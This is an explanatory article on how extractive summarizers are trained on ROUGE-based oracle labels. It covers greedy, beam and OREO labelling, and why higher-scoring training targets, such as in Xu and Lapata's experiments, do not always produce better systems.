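# When Optimising a Proxy Training Target Does Not Improve the System: Oracle Labels, ROUGE and Task Performance

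## How summarizers are trained and scored

A machine-learning system needs a training target that a computer can calculate, but there is often no formula for what people want from the system, such as a useful summary or a translation that reads well. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in training or evaluation in place of the quality people care about. This works as long as the two rise together. It can fail because a training target with a better score may not improve the trained system's score, or because a system that does score better may not produce output that readers like more.

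Automatic summarization, in which a program shortens a document while keeping its main points, is a good place to study both failures because its standard proxy, ROUGE, is simple enough to calculate by hand. ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words, word pairs or word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarization and found ROUGE in 79% of them. The second most common metric, BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them, appeared in 44%.

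### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive summarizer selects whole sentences from the document, while an abstractive summarizer writes new ones. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) illustrates the difference with a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a 400-foot observation wheel in Orlando. The extractive summary copies three sentences from the story, including one that begins with "Tough challenge:", apparently left over from a photo caption. The abstractive summary describes the stunt, the date and Wallenda's earlier walks in new sentences.

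Copied sentences are grammatical and add nothing that is not in the document, though a string of them can be repetitive or disjointed. Abstractive systems produce smoother text but sometimes make things up. Large language models, which generate abstractive summaries, have since changed the field, but extraction is still used where readers need to check the source. Rittikar and Ramanna (2026), in *LexLattice*, summarize European Union legal acts by selecting paragraphs, so that a reader can trace every provision in the summary to the article it came from.

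### The CNN/DailyMail dataset

Much of the evidence on training targets comes from one collection of news stories, which Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) originally built for *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* to train systems to answer questions about a text. They gathered about 93,000 articles from the CNN website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail's. Both outlets print a few bullet points with each story. *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) explains that journalists typically write these so that readers can take in the story quickly. Hermann's team blanked out a name in a bullet point and had the system fill it in from the article.

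*Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) turned this into a summarization dataset by rejoining each story's bullet points in their original order. The dataset has 286,817 training pairs. The average training article has 766 words in about 30 sentences, and the average summary has 53 words in just under four sentences. The bullet points, or highlights, serve as the reference summary, which is the human-written text researchers compare a system's summary with to score it.

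The highlights are mostly paraphrases. In *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, Liu and Lapata (2019) found that slightly more than half of the word pairs in them never occur in the article. An extractive summarizer can therefore seldom do more than partly match the reference, however well it chooses sentences.

### ROUGE

ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. For either one, count the items that the candidate summary and the reference share, crediting a repeated item only as many times as it occurs in both. Then:

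- precision = shared items / items in the candidate
- recall = shared items / items in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2 × shared items / (items in the candidate + items in the reference)

ROUGE-L replaces the shared items with the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the reference "police found the girl safe" and the candidate "the girl was found safe in london", that sequence is "the girl safe".

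| Score | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | found, the, girl, safe | 4/7 | 4/5 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 | "the girl" | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | the … girl … safe | 3/7 | 3/5 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Papers usually multiply these figures by 100, so that a ROUGE-1 of 0.67 appears as 67.

Researchers settled on F1 because precision and recall are each easy to exploit alone. Recall without a length limit favours long summaries, so a program that returned the entire article would score very well. Earlier work cut every summary at a fixed length to prevent this, but, as *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* points out, the limit differed between datasets, which made results hard to compare. F1 penalizes padding without requiring a fixed length.

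ROUGE scores take no account of meaning. Against the same reference, "police found the girl dead" gets 0.80 on ROUGE-1, 0.75 on ROUGE-2 and 0.80 on ROUGE-L, so a false sentence scores higher than the true one on all three. "Officers located the missing child unharmed" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference and gets 0.18 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2. These examples are hand-picked, and an average over thousands of articles can still be informative even when individual scores are misleading. Measuring how informative it is requires experiments with human judges.

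The reference is also only one of the summaries a competent person might have written. Casola and colleagues took 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with eleven human summaries each and scored each human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100. When they ranked summarization systems by ROUGE using one reference per article, and then again using a different one, the two rankings agreed only weakly or moderately. CNN/DailyMail supplies a single reference for each article, so one journalist's choice of words affects any score on it and any training target that researchers derive from that score.

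### Why the labels have to be invented

Extractive summarizers are usually trained as classifiers that predict whether each sentence in an article belongs in the summary. This training requires a label for each sentence, but the datasets contain only documents paired with reference summaries. Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou (2016), in *SummaRuNNer*, grant that manual labels might be more accurate, but annotation costs money, and their training set had more than 280,000 articles. They therefore generated the labels by computer from the reference summaries.

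One way to label sentences is to compare each one with the reference separately and mark it 1 if it resembles the reference closely enough. Narayan and colleagues apply this method to a CNN story about North Carolina's first case of Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and it marks 12 of the 31 sentences as belonging in the summary. Many of the 12 repeat one another, since two sentences that report the same fact will both resemble the reference. The aim, according to *Text Summarization with Oracle Expectation* (Xu and Lapata, 2022), is to choose sentences that are good as a set, not just individually.

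The alternative is to score whole selections of sentences. *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries* (Hirao, Nishino and colleagues, 2017) formally defines the oracle summary as the set of document sentences that has the highest ROUGE against the reference among all sets within a length limit. Oracle labels are 1 for the sentences in that set and 0 for all the others. "Oracle" means only that the search has access to the reference, which a summarizer working on a new article does not.

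Finding the true oracle is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as documents grow. A short news story of 30 sentences has only 4,060 possible sets of three, so one could try them all. Doing this for the whole training set would take more than a billion ROUGE calculations. Exhaustive search is infeasible for a legal act with over a hundred paragraphs, from which the summary may take dozens.

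### Greedy labelling

Nallapati and colleagues took a shortcut that became the standard method:

1. Start with an empty selection.
2. Try adding each remaining sentence in turn, and compute the ROUGE of the enlarged selection against the whole reference.
3. Keep the sentence that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat until no remaining sentence raises the score, or until the selection reaches a maximum size.
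5. Label the selected sentences 1 and the rest 0.

The choice of ROUGE score varies. Liu and Lapata maximize ROUGE-2, while Xu and Lapata use the mean of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) uses a quicker variant that ranks the sentences once by their similarity to the reference, then goes down the list and keeps each one that raises the whole selection's similarity by more than a set amount. In September 2026, Rittikar and Ramanna still described a greedy oracle as standard practice and used one themselves, with paragraphs in place of sentences.

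Narayan and colleagues' scores for the Chikungunya story illustrate the search on a real article. Each score is the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The best single sentence, about the virus being painful but not deadly, matches one of the three highlights almost word for word and scores 54.5. Adding the story's opening sentence, about the virus reaching North Carolina, raises the score to 57.5. Then adding a short sentence about other states also reporting cases raises it to 59.3, the highest score of any combination they list.

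That last pick is odd, because none of the highlights mentions other states. The oracle also leaves out a sentence that contains another of the highlights verbatim, on the parts of the world where the virus is mainly found. That sentence is 46 words long, mostly about something else, and F1 penalizes the extra length. The sentence about other states is short, so it incurs little penalty, and it happens to share a few words with the reference. The labels therefore train the network to include the short sentence and leave out the long one. This is correct for maximizing ROUGE, but an editor might well have chosen differently.

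In the Chikungunya story the greedy search arrives at the best combination on the list. It need not. Suppose the reference contains six facts, a to f, and the article has three sentences of equal length:

| Sentence | Reference facts it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, e |
| 3 | c, d, f |

In this example, the search can pick two sentences, and the score is the number of facts they cover. Greedy search picks sentence 1 first because it covers four facts, while sentences 2 and 3 cover three each. Either of those adds only one new fact, for a total of five. Sentences 2 and 3 together cover all six, but greedy search can't reach that pair because it never removes a sentence it has picked.

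With F1 as the score, the search stops even sooner. If each fact is one word and each sentence is five words long, sentence 1 alone has an F1 of 8/11, or 0.73. Adding either of the other sentences lowers it to 10/16, or 0.63, so the search stops with a single sentence. The pair it missed scores 12/16, or 0.75.

Hirao and colleagues note that, for recall, a greedy search which divides each gain by the sentence's length, and also checks the best single sentence, always reaches at least ½(1 − 1/e) of the best possible score, or about 32%. The guarantee depends on the score never falling as the selection grows, so it doesn't cover F1, which can fall, as the example shows. In practice the losses are much smaller than the guarantee allows. When Xu and Lapata ran a wider search that keeps many partial selections at once, it found a better-scoring oracle for roughly 8% to 20% of articles.

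Several selections can also tie for the highest score, because ROUGE only counts matches and different sentences can have the same number. Training on one of the tied selections treats the others as mistakes. Hirao and colleagues objected to this too, and called the quality of greedily produced training data "suspect".

### From labels to a summary

Liu and Lapata's BERTSUM is typical of the models trained on these labels. It adds layers to BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, that turn each sentence of the article into a vector that also reflects the surrounding sentences. A final layer converts each vector into a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the estimated probability that the sentence belongs in the summary.

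Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy between these scores and the labels. If yᵢ is the label of sentence i and pᵢ its score, the loss for an article is

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

For a sentence with label 1, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. For a sentence with label 0, these figures are swapped. The formula does not include ROUGE, which is used before training to decide which sentences are labelled 1. During training, a sentence that narrowly missed the oracle summary therefore has the same label, 0, as one unrelated to the story.

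At test time the system has no reference summary or labels. Nallapati and colleagues rank the sentences by score and take a fixed number from the top. They warn against simply keeping every sentence that scores above 0.5. An average article in their data has 28 sentences and its reference has three or four, so a network that rejected every sentence would be right about nine times in ten, and few sentences may score above 0.5. Liu and Lapata take the top three, skipping any sentence that shares a three-word sequence with one already chosen. This rule, called trigram blocking, keeps the summary from repeating itself, which sentence-by-sentence scores do little to prevent.

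In training, the network classifies sentences one at a time, but researchers then use its scores to rank the sentences and judge the top few together as a summary. Narayan and colleagues criticised cross-entropy training mainly for this mismatch and for its invented labels, and proposed reinforcement learning on ROUGE as the remedy.

### Where the chain can break

Several substitutions separate what a reader wants from what a finished summarizer does, and each uses something easier in place of something hard to work with.

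| Link | In a typical CNN/DailyMail summarizer |
|---|---|
| What readers want | The main points of the story, correct and quick to read |
| Metric | ROUGE F1 against the journalist's highlights |
| Target | Oracle labels from a greedy search on ROUGE |
| Loss | Cross-entropy between labels and scores, sentence by sentence |
| Deployed behaviour | The top three sentences by score, without repeated three-word sequences |

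The target-to-system gap, in the lower part of the table, occurs when a better-scoring training target does not produce a better-scoring trained system. Researchers can test for it by computing the ROUGE of the oracle summaries that two labelling methods find, training the same network on each set of labels, and checking whether the method with the higher-scoring oracles also produces the summarizer with the higher ROUGE. The comparison uses only ROUGE scores, so nobody has to read the summaries. Xu and Lapata warn that such gaps occur.

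The metric-to-quality gap is between the first two rows. It occurs when a better metric score does not mean better output for people or for the task. The sentence about the dead girl is a small example. ROUGE cannot reveal this gap, so finding it requires human judges or a task that someone performs using the summaries.

Rittikar and Ramanna describe agreement with the oracle as a proxy for their real goal, the quality of the system's final extract, and they add a second stage of training to optimize that quality directly. They measure it as the mean of three ROUGE scores, so the second stage can narrow only the target-to-system gap. Narrowing that gap does not show that the summaries serve readers of European law better. Similarly, if new labels leave a system's ROUGE unchanged, its summaries may still have become better or worse for readers in ways that ROUGE does not measure.

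## Experiments that change only the training labels

In an ICLR 2023 paper, Xu and Lapata tested for the target-to-system gap on five datasets. They trained BERTSUM with Liu and Lapata's settings throughout, and compared the usual greedy labels with labels from a wider search and labels that combine many good selections.

The datasets include CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Multi-News, Reddit and WikiHow. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and each Multi-News summary covers several news articles. Reddit consists of forum posts, and WikiHow of how-to articles whose subheadings serve as the summary. The systems select three sentences for CNN/DailyMail, two for XSum and Reddit, four for WikiHow and nine for Multi-News.

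### Beam labels and OREO labels

Greedy search keeps one selection at each step, while beam search keeps the best k. Beam search then tries adding every remaining sentence to each of these partial selections and keeps the best k results. Beam labels mark the sentences in the best selection found. A beam of two would have solved the earlier example with six facts, because it would keep sentence 1 and one of the other two sentences, and could then reach the better pair. Xu and Lapata used beams as wide as 256, although the best selection's score levelled off at a width of about 64.

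A beam search also returns other oracles that often score almost as high as the best one. In *Neural Extractive Text Summarization with Syntactic Compression*, Xu and Durrett (2019) therefore trained on five oracles at once, averaging the loss. They took the five from a beam of eight run over the first 30 sentences of each article. Their main experiments tested deleting unneeded phrases from the selected sentences, so they don't measure how much the averaging helped.

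Xu and Lapata put the averaging into the labels themselves. Their method, OREO (short for "oracle expectation"), gives a sentence a high label if it appears in many of the top-ranked selections, especially those with high ROUGE. Let Y₁ to Yₜ be the t best selections from the beam search and R(Y) the mean of a selection's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. The raw label of sentence i is

ℓ′ᵢ = (1/t) Σⱼ R(Yⱼ) · [1 if sentence i is in Yⱼ, otherwise 0]

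They then rescale the labels in each article so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

Suppose the three best selections are these:

| Selection | R |
|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 5 | 0.50 |
| Sentences 2, 4 and 5 | 0.48 |
| Sentences 2 and 4 | 0.46 |

Beam labels would mark only sentences 1 and 5. The raw OREO labels are 0.98/3 for sentence 5, 0.94/3 for sentences 2 and 4, and 0.50/3 for sentence 1. After rescaling, they are 1, 0.96 and 0.51. Sentence 1 therefore has a much lower label than sentences 2 and 4, even though it is in the winning selection and they are not.

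Something similar happens in a real CNN/DailyMail story about a missing 12-year-old girl. Among its first ten sentences, greedy search picks 2, 4 and 5, while beam search picks 1 and 5. OREO gives its highest label to sentence 2, followed by 4 (0.78), 1 (0.57) and 7 (0.56), which neither search picked. Sentence 5, the only one that both searches picked, gets 0.46.

BERTSUM needs no modification to learn from these labels, because cross-entropy works with any label between 0 and 1. A label of 0.78 pushes the network's score for that sentence towards 0.78.

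### Results on the five datasets

The table gives ROUGE-L for the oracle summaries and for the BERTSUM systems trained on each set of labels. Xu and Lapata scored OREO's oracle by taking the highest-labelled sentences, up to the number that the system selects.

| Dataset | Greedy oracle | Beam oracle | OREO oracle | Greedy system | Beam system | OREO system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 48.87 | 52.86 | 50.08 | 39.56 | 39.66 | 39.96 |
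| XSum | 23.57 | 23.71 | 20.07 | 17.16 | 17.66 | 17.81 |
| Multi-News | 44.27 | 46.40 | 46.14 | 41.53 | 41.50 | 41.71 |
| Reddit | 28.98 | 29.11 | 24.55 | 19.11 | 19.81 | 20.02 |
| WikiHow | 32.68 | 36.51 | 34.28 | 28.24 | 25.71 | 28.46 |

On CNN/DailyMail, using beam search instead of greedy search to build the labels raised the oracle's score by 3.99 points and the trained system's by 0.10. BERTSUM trained on greedy labels scored 2.89 points more than copying the first three sentences of each article, which scores 36.67. The oracle's gain from beam search was larger than that margin.

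The result was worse on WikiHow, where the oracle's score rose by 3.83 points and the system's fell by 2.53, erasing about half of the system's lead over copying the opening sentences. On Multi-News the oracle's score rose by 2.13 and the system's didn't change. Beam labels helped only on XSum and Reddit, where the oracle gained just 0.14 and 0.13 and the system gained 0.50 and 0.70. Five datasets are too few to conclude that better oracles do harm, but a developer who used the oracle's score to decide where to switch to beam labels would have chosen badly.

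OREO's oracle scores 3.50 points lower than the greedy oracle on XSum and 4.43 points lower on Reddit, but its system beats the greedy system by 0.65 and 0.91 points on those datasets, its largest gains. OREO's system is the best of the three on every dataset, though it leads the greedy system by only about 0.2 points on Multi-News and WikiHow.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020), which tested a different summarizer on CNN/DailyMail, gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.22 for scores on its test set of roughly 11,500 articles. A gain of 0.10 is well within that range. Reddit's test set has only 645 posts. If scores vary as much between posts as between news articles, the interval for Reddit is about four times as wide, or ±0.9, which makes both Reddit gains doubtful. The fall on WikiHow, with 6,000 test articles, is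 far too large to come from the choice of test articles. Comparing two systems on the same articles narrows these intervals. However, the intervals leave out variation between training runs, and Xu and Lapata give only one score for each combination.

OREO's lead over greedy labelling on all five datasets is more convincing than any single margin. If the labels made no difference, OREO would lead on all five about one time in 32. The comparison was slightly uneven, because Xu and Lapata chose the best of six combinations of beam width and t for each dataset on development data, and greedy labelling has no such settings. But they trained every system with settings that Liu and Lapata had developed for greedy labels, which may have put the other labelling methods at a disadvantage.

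The beam oracle scores in the table come from a beam width of 256, but the best training settings that Xu and Lapata list for XSum, Multi-News and WikiHow use a width of only 16. BERTSUM's training labels on those datasets may therefore have had slightly lower scores than those in the table. The search also maximized the mean of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, while the table gives ROUGE-L. This difference doesn't matter on CNN/DailyMail, because beam labels barely changed the system's ROUGE-1 (from 43.18 to 43.25) or ROUGE-2 (from 20.16 to 20.14).

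Xu and Lapata report no human ratings, so label selection and system evaluation both relied on ROUGE. This makes the failure of beam labels more striking, because those labels had scored better on the same family of metrics.

### Other domains, other languages and an abstractive system

Xu and Lapata next took the systems they had trained on CNN/DailyMail and ran them, without further training, on three of the other datasets.

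| Test dataset | Greedy | Beam | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 15.62 | 15.62 | 15.58 |
| Reddit | 17.06 | 17.64 | 17.71 |
| WikiHow | 25.39 | 24.77 | 25.62 |

Beam labels again did worst on WikiHow, this time when the labels came from news articles, so the earlier fall was probably not just due to one unlucky training run. The greedy system in this table was not trained on any how-to articles, yet it came within 0.32 points of the system trained on WikiHow's own beam labels.

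Xu and Lapata attribute OREO's small advantage outside news to the position of its labels. News stories put the main facts first, and greedy labels cluster heavily in the opening sentences, so the network learns to favour those sentences, which is less useful on forum posts or instructions. OREO labels spread further into the article. OREO has no advantage on XSum, which is also a news dataset.

The largest effects came from tests in other languages. The models were trained on English news, with half the words replaced by translations from bilingual dictionaries, and tested on German, Spanish, French, Russian and Turkish articles. With a multilingual version of BERT, the average ROUGE-L was 20.48 for greedy labels, 22.07 for beam and 22.50 for OREO. Nearly all of the difference came from German and Turkish. On German, greedy labels scored 22.68, beam 28.36 and OREO 29.13, so beam labels clearly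 helped.

With XLM-R, another multilingual model, the beam system scored 26.43 on German and the OREO system 31.47. Xu and Lapata give the OREO score as 2.72 points above greedy, which puts greedy at 28.75. Switching from greedy to beam labels therefore lowered the German score by 2.3 points with XLM-R, whereas it raised the score by 5.7 with the other model. Swings this large suggest that much besides the labels affects these scores. OREO's gain on German appears with both models, but it may be less stable than it looks.

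The labels also affect GSum, an abstractive system guided by an extractive summary. It trains with oracle summaries as guides and uses BERTSUM's summaries at test time. On CNN/DailyMail, GSum scored 41.23 with greedy guides, 41.26 with beam guides and 41.60 with OREO guides, while BART, the language model it builds on, scored 40.90 with no guide. Using OREO guides only at test time gave 41.33, and using them only in training gave 41.43, so most of the benefit required OREO in training.

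### Which part of OREO helps

OREO labels are fractions and draw on many selections. Xu and Lapata ran two checks to see whether either property alone could explain the gains.

The first experiment applied label smoothing, a standard technique that moves every label slightly away from 0 or 1, to the greedy and beam labels. No score changed by more than 0.03, so making the labels fractional is not enough to improve the scores if they still represent a single selection.

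The other check was a variant called ORMAX, which labels a sentence with the ROUGE of the best selection that contains it, instead of averaging over selections. Every sentence in the highest-scoring selection then shares the top label, so the oracle is the same as with beam search. Xu and Lapata call such labels bound-preserving, meaning that some threshold separates the original oracle's sentences from the rest. Although ORMAX draws on many selections and keeps the beam oracle's high score, it scored 39.76 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.20 below OREO and 0.10 above plain beam labels. In GSum, ORMAX and OREO tied. Xu and Lapata conclude that preserving the bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good system.

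How one averages also matters. OREO counts each of the top selections equally, apart from its ROUGE, and scored 40.69 on the CNN/DailyMail validation articles, against 40.45 for greedy. Four other weightings all did worse than equal weights:

| Extra weight for selections that | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| have higher ROUGE | 40.60 |
| rank higher | 40.50 |
| contain individually strong sentences | 40.42 |
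| are favoured by their position in the document | 40.26 |

The last two score below greedy labels, so averaging over many oracles does not always give a better target. The choice of weights made as much difference here as the switch from greedy labels to OREO.

To explain these results, Xu and Lapata proposed a measure called attainable summary knowledge, or ASK. An oracle's score is the ROUGE of the best case, in which the summarizer picks exactly the right set. BERTSUM scores each sentence separately, however, and then takes a fixed number n. ASK imitates this by drawing n sentences independently, with probabilities in proportion to their labels, and averaging the ROUGE of the results:

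ASK = E[ R({ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ}, S) ], where each ŷⱼ is sentence i with probability pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σₖ ℓₖ

Here S is the reference summary, ℓᵢ is the final label of sentence i, and E is the average over draws. If three sentences have label 1 and the rest have 0, three independent draws pick all three only 6 times in 27, or 22%, because the same sentence can be drawn more than once. An oracle whose score depends on having all three together will have a much lower ASK. An oracle with fewer than n sentences also does badly, because its labels don't indicate what else to pick.

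On the CNN/DailyMail validation articles, OREO had the lowest best-case score of the soft labels Xu and Lapata compared, but the smallest gap between that score and its ASK. The gap fits the system results better than the oracle scores do, but it is weaker as an explanation. ASK depends only on the labels and the reference, so it ignores how hard the labels are to predict from the article. A real system also takes the top n sentences and never picks one twice. Xu and Lapata plot ASK only for CNN/DailyMail. The WikiHow results would be a harder test, because a useful measure should predict that the beam labels would fail there.

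### Other ways of improving the oracle

Researchers have changed the oracle in several other ways, though few of their experiments isolate the labels as cleanly. One way is to replace the approximate search with an exact one. Hirao and colleagues found every highest-scoring oracle for news collections, typically hundreds of sentences long, from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2007. Their program explores a tree of possible selections, calculates an upper limit on the ROUGE that each branch could reach, and skips any branch whose limit is below the best score so far.

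The exact oracles scored far above the best summarizers of the time. Hirao's team also used them to evaluate systems by counting how many of a system's sentences belong to an oracle. The counts agreed significantly better with human judgement when they used all the tied oracles instead of one, which supports OREO's premise that a single oracle is an incomplete target. But these experiments tested evaluation, so they don't show whether exact oracles would make better training labels. They might not, because when Xu and Durrett searched exactly for the highest ROUGE recall under various length limits, the results often contained short sentences that merely filled the remaining space.

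*SupMMD* (2020) kept the greedy search but adjusted it for sentence length and balanced ROUGE-1 against ROUGE-2. On every dataset, the resulting oracles scored higher on both metrics than those from Liu and Lapata's method. Given the beam-search results on CNN/DailyMail and WikiHow, these higher scores are little reason to expect a better summarizer.

A more informative experiment judged the labels against hand-made alignments of news articles rather than by ROUGE. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* breaks documents and summaries into short statements, each a verb with its subject and objects, and matches them using a trained classifier. A sentence gets a label of 1 if it helps to cover the matched statements in the summary. These labels reached an F1 of 61.75, compared with 49.27 for labels from matching individual sentences by ROUGE and 49.50 for the usual greedy labels.

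They then replaced the sentence-matching labels in an existing summarizer with the new ones and changed nothing else. With three-sentence summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, ROUGE-L rose from 36.16 to 36.79. With two sentences it fell by 0.31, and with five it rose by 1.17. ROUGE-L rose at most lengths, but labels that agreed with people about 12 points more often raised it by only roughly half a point at the length that worked best. Since the labels improved by human standards, ROUGE may also not measure some of the benefit.

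Better matching may help more when summaries share few words with the source. In *Exploring Content Selection in Summarization of Novel Chapters*, Ladhak, Li and colleagues (2020) studied chapters of novels and their study-guide summaries, which paraphrase heavily. They report that a new way of matching summary sentences to chapter sentences significantly improved on earlier methods, both in automatic scores and in a pyramid analysis. For the pyramid analysis, crowd workers checked how much of the reference's content an extract covered.

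Extracting units smaller than a sentence also raises the oracle's score. Zhou, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *At Which Level Should We Extract?*, split sentences into clauses so that a system could extract only the useful part. The oracle's ROUGE-1 precision on CNN/DailyMail rose from 52.59 to 61.84. The trained system's precision rose from 36.93 to 39.22, about a quarter of the oracle's gain, and its F1 scores rose by 0.59 on ROUGE-1, 0.56 on ROUGE-2 and 1.39 on ROUGE-L.

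This system did improve along with the oracle, but Zhou and colleagues changed more than the labels. The network could now produce different summaries, and it stopped at about 60 words instead of after three sentences. Scores can rise without new labels; trigram blocking, for example, adds 0.64 to the ROUGE-1 of a similar BERT-based system. Human judges also ranked the clause-based summaries higher overall, but found them slightly less readable because some of the clauses were fragments. In ratings of 50 articles, unnecessary information appeared in 37% of the clause-based summaries and 54% of the sentence-based ones, and repetition in 29% and 49%.

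*OrderSum* (Kwon and Lee, 2025) provides the clearest case of a system improving along with its oracle. It kept the sentences of the greedy oracle but rearranged them to maximize ROUGE-L, which raised the oracle's score on CNN/DailyMail from 39.98 to 44.11. Kwon and Lee's system, trained to choose a good order as well as good sentences, scored 30.52, compared with 27.98 for a similar system that ignored order. These figures are not comparable with Xu and Lapata's, because Kwon and Lee calculate ROUGE-L on the whole summary as one text, while the more common version matches sentences separately and is insensitive to their order.

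To check that order was responsible for the gain, Kwon and Lee sorted the sentences in their system's summaries by the network's individual scores. ROUGE-L fell to 28.72, so most of the gain came from order. The gain was smaller on other datasets. On biomedical papers from PubMed, where summaries have six or seven sentences, the system scored 21.19, slightly below the 21.38 of MatchSum, an earlier system.

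BERTSUM could not have used this better oracle, because rearranging the same sentences leaves the yes-or-no labels unchanged. Kwon and Lee had to change the network and the loss so that order could affect training.

### Greedy labels in newer systems

No one seems to have directly replicated Xu and Lapata's comparison with a newer model, and greedy labels remain common. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe greedy labels as the usual choice but call the resulting oracle "sub-optimal".

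Researchers have also used labels of this kind to train extractors built on large language models. In *Scaling Up Summarization*, Debiane and Hemamou (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B and ChatGLM2-6B to classify sentences in long scientific papers, using labels from a search that maximizes the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. On PubMed, their best system reached a ROUGE-L of 45.96, against 45.10 for the best earlier extractor in their comparison and 55.92 for the oracle. The much larger models thus gained less than a point and remained about ten points below the oracle, though no system should be expected to match an oracle that has access to the reference. Because Debiane and Hemamou used only one set of labels, their results can't show whether OREO would help models of this size.

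Kwon and Lee also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, without training it on labels. They gave it three examples with rearranged oracles and asked it to extract sentences. It scored 38.16 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, below the 40.14 for copying each article's first three sentences. Three examples therefore did not teach it to match the journalists' highlights, though its summaries may still have been good.

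Rittikar and Ramanna's September 2026 system had a second stage of training, directly on ROUGE, which tested whether the greedy oracle had left room for improvement. On English legal acts, this stage raised ROUGE-1 from 54.81 to 54.96 and ROUGE-L from 36.04 to 36.57, while ROUGE-2 fell from 24.64 to 24.57. Since training on the metric itself added so little, a higher-scoring oracle would probably not have helped this network much either.

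## Why the highest-scoring labels can be poor targets

In Xu and Lapata's experiments, beam search produced labels that matched the reference summaries more closely, but the systems trained on them were often no better, and on WikiHow they were worse. This may be partly because the search compares sentences with the reference, while the summarizer has only the article.

### The summarizer cannot see the reference

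Suppose that three journalists would each write a different highlight for the same article, and that nothing in the article shows which of them wrote the real one. The summarizer has to pick one sentence. Three specialist sentences each match one journalist's highlight closely, and a general sentence partly matches all of them. These are their ROUGE scores:

| Sentence | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Average |
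|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Specialist 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Specialist 3 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 33.3 |
| General | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The oracle is always the specialist for the reference at hand, so oracle labels score 60. Across many such articles, each specialist is labelled 1 a third of the time and the general sentence never is. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the network's score for each sentence equals the fraction of the time that sentence is labelled 1, so a network that minimises it gives each specialist 1/3 and the general sentence 0. The network therefore picks a specialist, which scores (60 + 20 + 20)/3 = 33.3 on average. Labels that marked the general sentence would score 50, 10 points below the oracle labels. But a system trained on them would also score 50, 16.7 points above the system trained on oracle labels.

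The numbers don't have to be this extreme. The general sentence is the best choice whenever it scores more than 33.3, but the oracle doesn't select it if it scores less than 60.

The general rule behind the example is a mathematical inequality. Let S be the reference, Y a selection of sentences, R(Y, S) its ROUGE, and E the average over the references that could accompany the article. Then

E[ max over Y of R(Y, S) ] ≥ max over Y of E[ R(Y, S) ]

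The left side is the score of a perfect oracle, which can make a different selection for each reference. The right side is the highest average score any summarizer can achieve, because it must make its selection without the reference. A better label search brings the oracle's score closer to the left side but doesn't change the right side, so a summarizer may be unable to achieve some or all of the oracle's gain.

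OREO labels do better in this example. With the two best selections for each reference, the matching specialist gets a label of 1 and the general sentence gets 0.83. Averaged over the three references, the label is 0.33 for each specialist and 0.83 for the general sentence, so the trained system picks the general sentence and scores 50. For each individual reference, the matching specialist still has the highest label, so OREO's oracle also scores 60. Two sets of labels with the same oracle score can therefore produce systems that score 16.7 points apart.

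Statisticians would describe this failure using the idea of a surrogate loss, an easily minimized loss that stands in for one that is hard to minimize. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it perfectly, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also minimizes the loss that matters. Cross-entropy is consistent for predicting labels, since a network with the right probabilities makes the fewest errors by accepting every sentence with a probability above 0.5. The example shows that cross-entropy on oracle labels is not consistent for ROUGE. Training the network to predict each possible summary's ROUGE with squared error would be consistent, because squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the summary's average ROUGE, which is 33.3 for each specialist sentence and 50 for the general one. But even a short article has thousands of possible summaries, and the network would have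 to predict a score for each.

A better model helps only if the article contains clues to the reference. If the network could guess the journalist correctly with probability c, picking that journalist's specialist would score 60c + 20(1 − c) on average, which is more than 50 only if c is above 0.75. Casola and colleagues found that human summaries of the same article average a ROUGE-L of only 28.5 against one another, which suggests that the wording is hard to guess. That figure doesn't measure how much of a real oracle's lead is unattainable, and CNN/DailyMail can't be used to measure it because it has only one reference per article.

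### Teachers with extra information

Robotics researchers call a version of this problem the imitation gap. They often train a "teacher" program with information that won't be available when the system is used, then train a "student" program to copy the teacher. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), for example, the teacher might have the exact distances to nearby obstacles while the student has only camera images.

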